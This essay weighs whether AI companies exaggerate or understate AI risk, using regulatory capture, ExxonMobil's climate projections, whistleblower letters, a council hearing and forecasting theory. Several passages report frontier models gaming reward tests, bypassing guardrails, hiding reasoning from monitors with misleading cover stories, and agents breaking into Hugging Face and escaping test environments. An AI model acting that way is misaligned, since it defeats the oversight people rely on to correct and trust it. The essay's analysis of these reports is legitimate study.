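Warnings of extinction may also do little to rouse the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises more when a message deals with jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers, who favour public mobilisation, report that campaigns about extinction have not sustained it. One could conclude that such warnings are too weak to displace much concern about other harms. A cynic could reply that a company afraid of regulation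 would prefer the public to discuss a danger that does not lead to protests.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs an AI safety advocacy group, makes almost the same accusation, though he fears catastrophe. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to prevent catastrophe. Kokotajlo and Shoker both think the companies are steering the conversation, but they disagree completely about what the public should discuss instead.

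### Regulatory capture

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, is the usual source for the model of how a firm can gain from a rule that seems to restrain it. Yandle had joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, ready to teach the regulators economics. To his surprise, people from the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. He concluded that industry wants protection from competition, and that a well-designed rule can provide it while people believe the rule exists for the public's benefit.

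His example was the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave the laws their moral standing, and politicians could accept the support of both groups.

The two groups support the same law but want different details in it. Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that a bootlegger would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but never a ban on drinking it. His best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install costly scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because the clean coal mined in the West had lost its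 advantage. Yandle's warning signs include stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for existing producers, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result.

In AI, the Baptists would be worried academics and safety non-profits, and the bootleggers would be the largest companies. Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* applied the model to Altman's request for regulation in his Senate testimony of May 2023. The model doesn't fit perfectly, because Yandle's bootleggers stay out of sight and are "simply in it for the money", while Altman and Amodei do much of the public advocacy themselves. They could be what Yandle called bootleggers in Baptist costumes, or they could be sincere and still stand to profit. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, notes that such alliances "need not be cynical".

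Amodei wants the government to require independent evaluators inside every frontier company. Kinzinger allows that this may be a good idea, but says it would benefit giant companies, which already have the lawyers, compliance staff and billions to absorb the rule, while start-ups don't. Rolfes expects the leading companies to shut competitors out of the sector, "using the safety as the reason". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

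LeCun worries most about restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and change. At a Paris technology fair in 2026 he said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He worries more about centralised control of AI than about extinction, and told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, that such control is the biggest danger because AI "will mediate all of our information diet". LeCun has an interest too. He championed open models at Meta, and heavy rules might hurt challengers like his new company, AMI Labs.

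Whether a rule would shut out challengers depends on whom it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Such a law would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not a start-up, the reverse of the scrubber rule. It could still protect the leaders from a firm about to become large. A law that held developers responsible for everything people did with their models would burden open models most, whatever the size of the firm. Yandle's signs are therefore more useful than the fact that a company has asked for regulation, and readers can look for them in the bill Anthropic has drafted.

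Some former officials have nearly the opposite worry, that the companies will escape strict rules. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that tests AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies are not asking for more oversight by that agency. Instead, he said, they are promising to set their own auditing terms and choose who evaluates them. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, noted that there are no universal standards for testing AI systems, as there are for aviation or restaurants. The companies are therefore offering to help write the standards they will be tested against. Stosz now works at Transluce, a lab that evaluates models for the companies, so he has a stake in how evaluation is organised, though he is criticising the lab's own clients.

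A voluntary audit doesn't keep start-ups out of the market, because they can ignore it. For both worries to come true, the companies would need a scheme that is expensive to join and lenient on its members. This is possible, but nobody has yet shown that they are proposing one. Trump's refusal to regulate also prevents them from getting a federal version for now. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Timothy Noah (2026) takes probably the most natural position for someone who accepts the capture charge and still fears AI. He thinks that Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, and that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

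### The days after Coxon's post

Kinzinger bases his suspicion partly on timing. Jacob Coxon accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in the September posts that announced his resignation. Within days Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and within another day Altman and Musk, his fiercest rivals, had agreed with him. Kinzinger doesn't claim that anyone staged this, but he calls it a "convenient sequence of events" and argues that rivals don't agree so fast unless the deal suits all of them.

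Amodei, at least, held his position before Coxon's post. In June, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from a slowdown if other developers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). That month Amodei also published an essay that compared future AI systems to "weaponizable nuclear materials", as quoted in *Anthropic Armageddon*, a hostile opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. So Coxon may have influenced the timing of Amodei's September remarks, but Amodei already held the view. A cynic can still point out that the June blog post came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public.

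The speed of the agreement is weak evidence too. Altman and Musk might have agreed quickly because the rules would protect them, or because the same break-in in July had alarmed them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of such quick agreement was 0.6 if they mainly wanted protection and 0.5 if they were mainly frightened. A listener who had given each explanation a 50% chance would then give protection 0.3 / 0.55, or about 55%.

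Not every AI company joined in. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump that there had been too much alarmism, according to the Associated Press. A slowdown would probably hurt Nvidia's sales, so his view deserves as much suspicion as the warnings from the companies that buy its chips.

### What follows from a motive

The warnings could serve the companies and still be true. Kinzinger accepts this, and says that he distrusts the executives "not because the danger is fake". Bode and LeCun think that the fear of extinction is baseless, but they need other arguments for that, such as LeCun's claim that the recent incidents were preventable failures of badly designed test environments. Scott Alexander answers the charge that the leaders invented the danger with evidence that they were worried before they had companies, but this doesn't settle whether they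 are right.

Critics can reply that they only have to remove a reason for believing the warnings, without proving them false. If an executive would warn whether or not the danger was real, a listener who thought the danger 10% likely before his warning should still think so afterward. The listener should lower that estimate only if the executive would be more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. A company might conceivably behave that way, for instance by hyping harmless models and hiding dangerous ones for fear of lawsuits, but critics rarely argue this.

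The reply also affects listeners who got their 10% from the companies in the first place. Someone whose fear of AI comes mostly from interviews with Amodei and Altman can't discount their next warning without also reconsidering his starting point. He has to ask what he would believe without them, using evidence that doesn't depend on their word, such as Hugging Face's own records of the break-in.

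## The view that the companies play the danger down

Other critics think the companies say too little about the danger. A firm can talk freely about what AI may do in ten years and still understate the risk of the product it sells today. Few customers will cancel a subscription over a warning about future superintelligence, but admitting that the current chatbot harms some of its users could bring lawsuits and new rules.

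*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that profit may keep corporate labs from fully studying or publicising findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. One example is Character.ai, where lawsuits allege that the company's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. The paper also criticises companies' disclosures for dealing almost entirely with malicious use and leaving out the harm a product may do in ordinary commercial use. The companies have since said much more about models that misbehave on their own, but this doesn't address the harm a chatbot may do to a teenager when it works as designed.

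*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology firms' funding of research with the tobacco industry's. It cites leaked documents in which Google's public relations staff told the company's scientists to "strike a positive tone".

### ExxonMobil's projections

Several of these critics compare AI firms with tobacco and oil companies. The documents on ExxonMobil are detailed enough for researchers to measure the gap between what its scientists knew and what the company said.

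Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal ExxonMobil documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists for *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They found 16 projections of global temperature, dating from 1977 to 2003, in seven internal memos and five published papers. ExxonMobil scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16, usually with academic partners. The researchers then compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019.

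Ten of the 16 projections agreed with observed warming over time, within the margin of error. Twelve agreed when warming was measured relative to the build-up of greenhouse gases, which is fairer to a forecaster who got the physics right but guessed emissions wrong.

The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, while 18 academic and government projections from roughly the same period averaged 0.19°C. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of a prediction of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no more accurate than the no-warming prediction scores zero. The company's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%.

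In public the company took a very different line:

| Subject | What company scientists found | What the company or its chief executive said |
|---|---|---|
| Human influence | Projections with an uncertainty of ±21%, which ruled out zero human-caused warming | 2000: science "is not now able to confirm" significant warming from fossil fuels |
| Climate models | 1982: carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million brings 1.3°C more warming than 450 | 2015: "the models simply are not that good" |
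| When warming would show | Reports from 1979 to 1985: around 2000, give or take five years | 2004: "scientific uncertainties" still limit judgements about the human role |
| A coming ice age | 1977: warming would exceed anything in 150,000 years | 1997: "prophets of doom" had once predicted an ice age |

The researchers have interests of their own. The article discloses that two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell fossil-fuel shares. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped to pay for the work of Supran and colleagues. But anyone can read the memos and check them against the temperature record, so these interests could do little to distort the result. A more serious limit is that the researchers could only study documents that had become public. Five of the twelve sources were also published papers, so the company did not keep all of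 its science secret, though its executives cast doubt on the same conclusions.

The memos became public in 2015, decades after the scientists wrote them, so someone who listened to the company in 1990 could not have known about them. If an AI company were doing the same thing now, its employees would probably be the first to notice.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike ExxonMobil, which denied the danger of its products, AI companies have publicly described the danger of theirs. In May 2023, Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors (Tom's Hardware, *Frontier AI employees alarmed*). When OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", it also raised serious unresolved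 questions about AI systems that help build more powerful ones (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) pointed to tobacco and oil companies and concluded that people in the AI industry could not be relied on to support rules against their own interests. OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked for regulation, although a rule may benefit the firm that asks for it, as Yandle's bootleggers show. The prediction fits some other people in the industry better. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries have used to put off regulation. It also criticises a political article on AI in which five of the seventeen authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, did not disclose their ties to companies that regulation might affect.

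ExxonMobil also had a specific estimate to hide, because its scientists could calculate warming per decade from known physics. AI companies have no comparable theory for calculating how likely their models are to cause a catastrophe, so they may have no secret estimate, or only estimates as rough as the ones their executives already give in interviews.

The suspicion is still reasonable when a company warns of distant, general dangers but doesn't disclose an immediate, specific one. Tom's Hardware notes that the safety bill Anthropic has proposed applies only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. A company whose chatbot had harmed one customer would therefore lose nothing by supporting the bill, though a law about catastrophes needs some threshold, and ordinary courts can deal with smaller harms.

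### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them came from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously, according to Time. The six included all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

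"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, says that the companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work, and how likely various kinds of harm are. The companies have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with the public. The signatories don't trust all of them to share it voluntarily, because the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. The signatories don't believe special corporate structures are enough to change that, and this would presumably apply to Anthropic's trust as well.

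That leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements silence them, and whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks in question break no law. The letter therefore asks companies to commit to four principles:

1. They will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop criticism about risk, or retaliate by withholding vested shares or other benefits.
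2. They will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will let current and former employees criticise them openly about risk, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They will not punish people who publish confidential information about risk after other channels have failed.

The signatories accept that, once a proper anonymous channel exists, people should try it before going public.

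The letter gives no example of a danger that a company hid, and according to the letter, the companies have acknowledged risks as grave as human extinction. The charge is therefore milder than the one against ExxonMobil. The public has heard about the danger in general but can't see the test results that would show how serious it is at present. The signatories were in a good position to know that such information existed and that contracts stopped them from discussing it, but their view of what the companies would do with it was a prediction.

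A week before the letter, OpenAI announced that it had begun training its next frontier model and had formed a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its own board members, VentureBeat reported. By the letter's reasoning, that committee would not count as independent oversight.

Voluntary openness has declined since then, at least by one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in a year, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report, as quoted in Axios' *We've been warned* (2026). The score doesn't show why companies disclose less, and they may be keeping details from rivals rather than hiding dangers. Whatever the reason, the signatories' prediction has held up fairly well.

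### What staff told Axios in November 2026

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. She cites more than two dozen sources, inside and outside the companies, who are familiar with the internal debates. They told her the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

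The account describes two technical problems. First, companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests. More capable models get better at cheating on these tests, for instance by getting around safety guardrails when this raises the score. Second, researchers used to have models write out their reasoning step by step so that a monitor could catch a dangerous plan, but the newest models show less of it. Sources said that some hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story".

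Staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problems are fixable, others want the companies to stop training new models, and a third group would keep future frontier models for internal use.

The complaint that executives are "out of touch" has a narrower basis. Mills attributes it to "multiple" employees, not two dozen, and they are describing how they feel about their managers. Their fear that executives will choose profit over safety is a forecast. International Business Times UK's *Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous To Release Safely* points out that the article names none of the employees and includes no response from executives to the charge about profit. Readers can't tell whether a given source ran the tests or only heard about them. Two dozen is also a small number when Anthropic alone has thousands of workers, and alarmed employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter.

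But employees had good financial reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic had been on the stock market for five days, and its staff could not yet sell most of their shares. Saying that the company's best model can't be released is bad for the share price, so Anthropic's employees were speaking against their own financial interest. They risked less by speaking anonymously than they would have under their own names, and sources outside the companies did not face this risk.

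The account is weak evidence that executives play down the danger in public. Mills quotes Altman calling his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The staff seem to be complaining that executives talk about the risk but don't grasp how bad it has become, or don't act on it.

### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council heard from both former insiders and AI companies as it considered ten bills to regulate AI. Jacob Coxon came voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). Meta agreed to take part, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did so only after the Council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *We are racing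 to build and grow our own adversary* (2026), which also says that the four companies' representatives testified under oath. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI ignored a subpoena, and the Council held a second hearing about it a week later.

The former insiders both made forecasts and reported on current practice at the companies. Coxon thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Coxon also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies "and people do not check it that carefully anymore" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). He had left Anthropic only weeks earlier, so he was in a position to know this, at least about his colleagues there.

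Turner described trying to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon. He said he sent Hassabis 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures, which Hassabis passed to two senior policy executives, and that Google signed before the executives had finished reading. Turner named the people involved, any of whom could contradict him. His account concerned weapons and surveillance, which are nearer dangers than extinction.

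Council Speaker Julie Menin asked the company representatives to estimate the chance of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none of these was "remotely acceptable" (KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026)). Menin called this "flippant at best" and concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk.

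Not knowing may be the honest answer, since Coxon and Turner gave different numbers and neither has a method that others could check. But Dwyer also said that companies should not train models unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that humans can keep them under control. Seven weeks later, Mills's sources said that OpenAI and Anthropic had models that nobody could reliably control. If the sources are right, OpenAI was not meeting the standard that its own representative had set under oath.

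The representatives were less forthcoming about ordinary harm. Ya Libnan reports that Menin was frustrated not to get direct answers to several questions, including who would be legally liable when a model causes serious financial loss or death. Alice Friend of Google said that whatever is illegal without AI is still illegal with it, which leaves open whether the developer or the user would be liable. Such answers fit the suspicion that the companies play the danger down better than anything they said about catastrophe. An oath makes lying risky but doesn't prevent vague answers. Three of the four representatives worked on policy. The fourth, Logan Graham, runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

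OpenAI had written to the Council that it tests models for dangerous capabilities and "concerning behavior", and monitors its safeguards for failures (CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*). Kokotajlo said that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on their alignment tests, though he no longer worked at OpenAI and was relying on what others had disclosed. Both statements can be true, and if they are, a company could publish its test results honestly and still reassure people more than it should.

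### The companies' answer

The companies can reply that they publish what they find. Anthropic issues risk reports on its models, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In reply to Mills, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. As Mills reports the replies, neither company disputed what the staff said about the models.

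How much credit an incident disclosure earns depends partly on whether outsiders would have learned of the incident anyway. Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be candid or secretive. If the victim already has evidence, a candid company might disclose the incident with probability 0.95 and a secretive one with probability 0.8, since hiding it would be pointless. After the disclosure, the listener's belief that the company is candid rises only to

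(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.475 / 0.875, or 54%.

If nobody outside the company could have discovered the incident, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.2, and the same calculation gives 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why OpenAI deserves only modest credit for admitting to the break-in, since Hugging Face had its own records. OpenAI deserves more credit for disclosing details that only it could have known, though how quickly it came forward also matters.

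Risk reports are harder to judge because the company chooses the questions, runs most of the tests and writes the conclusions. Anthropic's reassurance in August 2026 rested partly on its models' lack of ability. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and Mills's sources were describing models far more powerful than the ones on sale.

The legal consequences that might make a prospectus seem more candid also give a company a reason to list existential risk in it, whether or not its executives worry about that risk. One of the accusations in the lawsuits against ExxonMobil is that it misled its shareholders, and a company that includes the warning is better protected against that accusation.

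## The view that inside access does not make anyone an authority on catastrophe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not assume that anyone inside an AI company knows how great the danger is, though people who argue over whether the companies exaggerate or understate it usually do. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they complain that everyone takes the people raising the alarm for geniuses and asks only whether they are good or evil. They think the warnings may be sincere but wrong.

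Someone who holds this view can still believe nearly everything insiders say about their own systems. A mechanic knows why a car's brakes failed, but that doesn't qualify her to predict how many people will die on the roads in the next ten years. Similarly, a researcher who has read the logs can explain how an agent got out of its test environment, but whether AI kills everyone also depends on governments, criminals, armies and biology.

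### Numbers without a method

In September 2026, "p(doom)" figures, people's estimates of the probability that AI destroys humanity, were widely reported in the news. Narayanan and Kapoor responded by reposting a 2024 essay under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They say the main effect of p(doom) is to "launder vague intuitions and fears" by turning them into numbers, and that the new estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. In a new preface, they say they approve of most forecasting and aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan himself advises a panel of experts who make forecasts about AI. But they want policymakers to know that these estimates don't come from a validated model or method, unlike almost all the other forecasts policymakers see.

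The original essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. One way is to count past cases, as an insurer does when it predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and an insurer that chose a different one might change its answer by about 20%. Human extinction by AI has no such class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

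Forecasters can also use theory. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from how impact frequency changes with asteroid size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, people have tried to predict how much computing power a human-level system needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Even if they are right, their result provides no information about loss of control.

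That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor write that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. They were describing participants in a late 2022 forecasting tournament, who had written down their reasons. Some imagined AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, and others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. The description fits those participants well, but it does not obviously fit employees in 2026 who have watched unreleased models at work, and the repost adds no argument that what such employees see is irrelevant to extinction.

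Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record would help, because a forecaster who overestimates rare events can score almost as well as one who doesn't. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is wrong on one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. With a floor of ε = 0.01, G's average logarithmic score is worse than F's by an amount on the order of ε², or 0.0001. Luck makes their average scores differ by about √(0.1/N) after N forecasts each, which becomes much smaller than ε² only when N is on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million.

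A weakness of the example is that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, chance affects both their scores about equally, and a calculation on the same assumptions gives roughly 100,000 forecasts instead. Insiders' estimates are also often 10% or more, and a forecaster who never went below 10% would be detectable after roughly 1,000 shared questions. But someone could be accurate about elections and still greatly overestimate the chance of extinction, and no number of election questions would reveal the error.

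Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a minister who restricts the release of open models because of a 10% risk estimate has to be able to explain where the 10% comes from. This is a good standard for laws, but it doesn't tell a listener what to believe. They also decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. A commenter under the essay replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase it.

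### Experts outside their field

Philosophy may supply the argument missing from the repost. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2019) defines an epistemic trespasser as someone who is competent in one field but passes judgement in another where he isn't. On Ballantyne's account, expertise takes both evidence and the skill to interpret it. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When studies didn't find these effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud. Makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign, but nothing in the story suggests that he was lying.

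Ballantyne's less obvious cases involve what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. His example is the cause of the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question of this kind.

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in May 2026 that the risk of AI misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society can withstand attacks. The people who trained a model may know better than anyone which software flaws it can find, but they have no special insight into how quickly hospitals and water companies will repair those flaws.

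Politics and deterrence are even further from the work of people at AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons needed treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and that these efforts were enforceable partly because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material. Skill at reinforcement learning doesn't help much in predicting whether rival states would keep an agreement to slow down, or whether the threat of retaliation would restrain an attacker.

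Technologists may also misjudge how fast institutions change. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan tells Mounk that AI's growing abilities will take decades to affect the world because there are so many bottlenecks in between. Mounk recalls that in 2017 someone now very famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. This is only an anecdote. Slow adoption by businesses is also less reassuring about attackers, who, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, don't have to reorganise a company before they can do harm.

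Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* repeats a charge by Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, that most people inside AI who expect doom know very little about the fields they imagine extinction coming from. This sounds plausible for many researchers, but the article offers no evidence about what they know, and some may have studied those fields.

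Courts in common-law countries generally limit ordinary witnesses to what they observed and the kind of judgement anyone makes in daily life, and leave specialised opinions to qualified experts. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* adds that expert witnesses should not stray outside their field even if they admit they are doing so. Under these rules, Jacob Coxon could have told a court how carefully his colleagues checked AI-written code, as he told the New York City Council, but a judge would probably have stopped him from saying that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control.

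Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that when Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god". It also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that the news treats people in the industry as the experts while it ignores critics or puts them in a "sceptics box".

### Who the experts would be

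The obvious reply is that nobody is an expert on AI catastrophe. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who decides which group of experts owns which territory, and criticises Ballantyne for neglecting the possible benefits of trespassing. A virologist who gives odds on an AI-made plague is also trespassing if she doesn't know how models behave, and so are Narayanan and Kapoor when they predict how institutions will respond. In their main paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect people and organisations to stay in control of advanced AI, though they present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, disputes much of the paper in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control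 it without aligning it. Neither side can point to a past case that settles the dispute.

The experts best qualified to study a risk are sometimes not interested in it. Narayanan and Kapoor think Dario Amodei exaggerated a little when he warned that swarms of AI agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet", but they say the idea deserves study. They say cybersecurity researchers have the right skills for this but don't seem to find it worth thinking about. Narayanan was teaching students about cascading failures of the internet five years ago. If specialists neglect a question, a worried person outside their field may have the most considered opinion available.

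Ballantyne thinks people may investigate questions beyond their competence, but objects when they hold confident opinions about them. According to Axios, a 10% risk estimate can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology, which is very different from Pauling's certainty about vitamin C. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassing is justified more often than philosophers have thought, provided the trespasser has relevant skills and evidence and knows when and to whom to defer. A listener can check the last condition by asking whether an insider who fears engineered plagues takes virologists' views on them seriously.

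The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks that predictions vary so much because "we are clueless". The spread means that many forecasters must be badly wrong, but some may still be better informed than others, and Véliz herself thinks that people with a good record of prediction are probably closer to the truth. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected the comparisons people have made and found that they could support a starting estimate for extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range is so wide that new evidence about actual systems could matter a great deal.

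The 2022 tournament is a poor test of whether inside evidence matters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, subject experts and skilled forecasters agreed on questions with clear past data, such as global warming, and disagreed on events that had never happened, such as global nuclear war. Peter McCluskey, one of the skilled forecasters, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. An insider who has seen unpublished tests in 2026 has more evidence than those experts had, if the tests are relevant to the question.

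### One argument, step by step

Axios reports that Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that if we build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects us to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. He had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and turn out safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His alarm, like Altman's, is therefore a change of position and counts for more. But he had only just returned to OpenAI, so he probably learned little there that changed his mind.

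The argument for catastrophe begins with someone building superintelligence. Insiders know their firms' training plans, the results of unreleased models and how much of the research AI already does. This makes them good judges of the next model, but less good judges of one several generations later. Inside access doesn't help them answer the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* that superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is incoherent. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers a similar objection by arguing that each GPT model is more intelligent than the last, and that at some point one will exceed human intelligence. Making or rejecting this argument doesn't require inside information.

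Catastrophe also requires that the builders go ahead without better alignment. Insiders have their greatest advantage in judging whether they will. They know which methods work on the newest models and whether anyone has a plan for stronger ones, and Hubinger says that Anthropic has none. They also have some idea whether their executives would wait. But it is much harder for Anthropic's staff to tell whether a government would intervene or a rival would hold back.

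Catastrophe then requires people to lose control permanently. The details of past incidents matter at this step, and outsiders disagree about them. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) insists that the systems that ran wild were still controlled by people who had encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying attention. Investigators can test that claim against logs, but logs can't show whether a far more capable system would evade its handlers, let alone whether the loss of control would be permanent. Whether people could regain control depends on who could shut down data centres, repair networks and coordinate in an emergency.

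Finally, for the forecasts to come true, most people have to die. Some insiders know how much a model can help someone make a weapon, because their companies test for it, but whether the weapon would kill most people depends on biology, logistics and war. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, including Michael Vermeer, examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible routes to extinction. They concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. Vermeer calls the forecasts "prophecies" that rest on untestable assumptions. The RAND findings are stronger evidence against Hubinger, who spoke of all humans dying, than against Christiano, who said only that most people could die. A superintelligence might overcome constraints that would stop a terrorist, but training models gives insiders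 no obvious advantage in judging whether it would.

The table multiplies invented probabilities for the four steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Outsider | Insider | Insider who accepts a sceptical specialist's view of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence soon | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| They do so without better alignment | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
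| People permanently lose control | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Most people die | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| All four | 1.5% | 5.1% | 0.26% |

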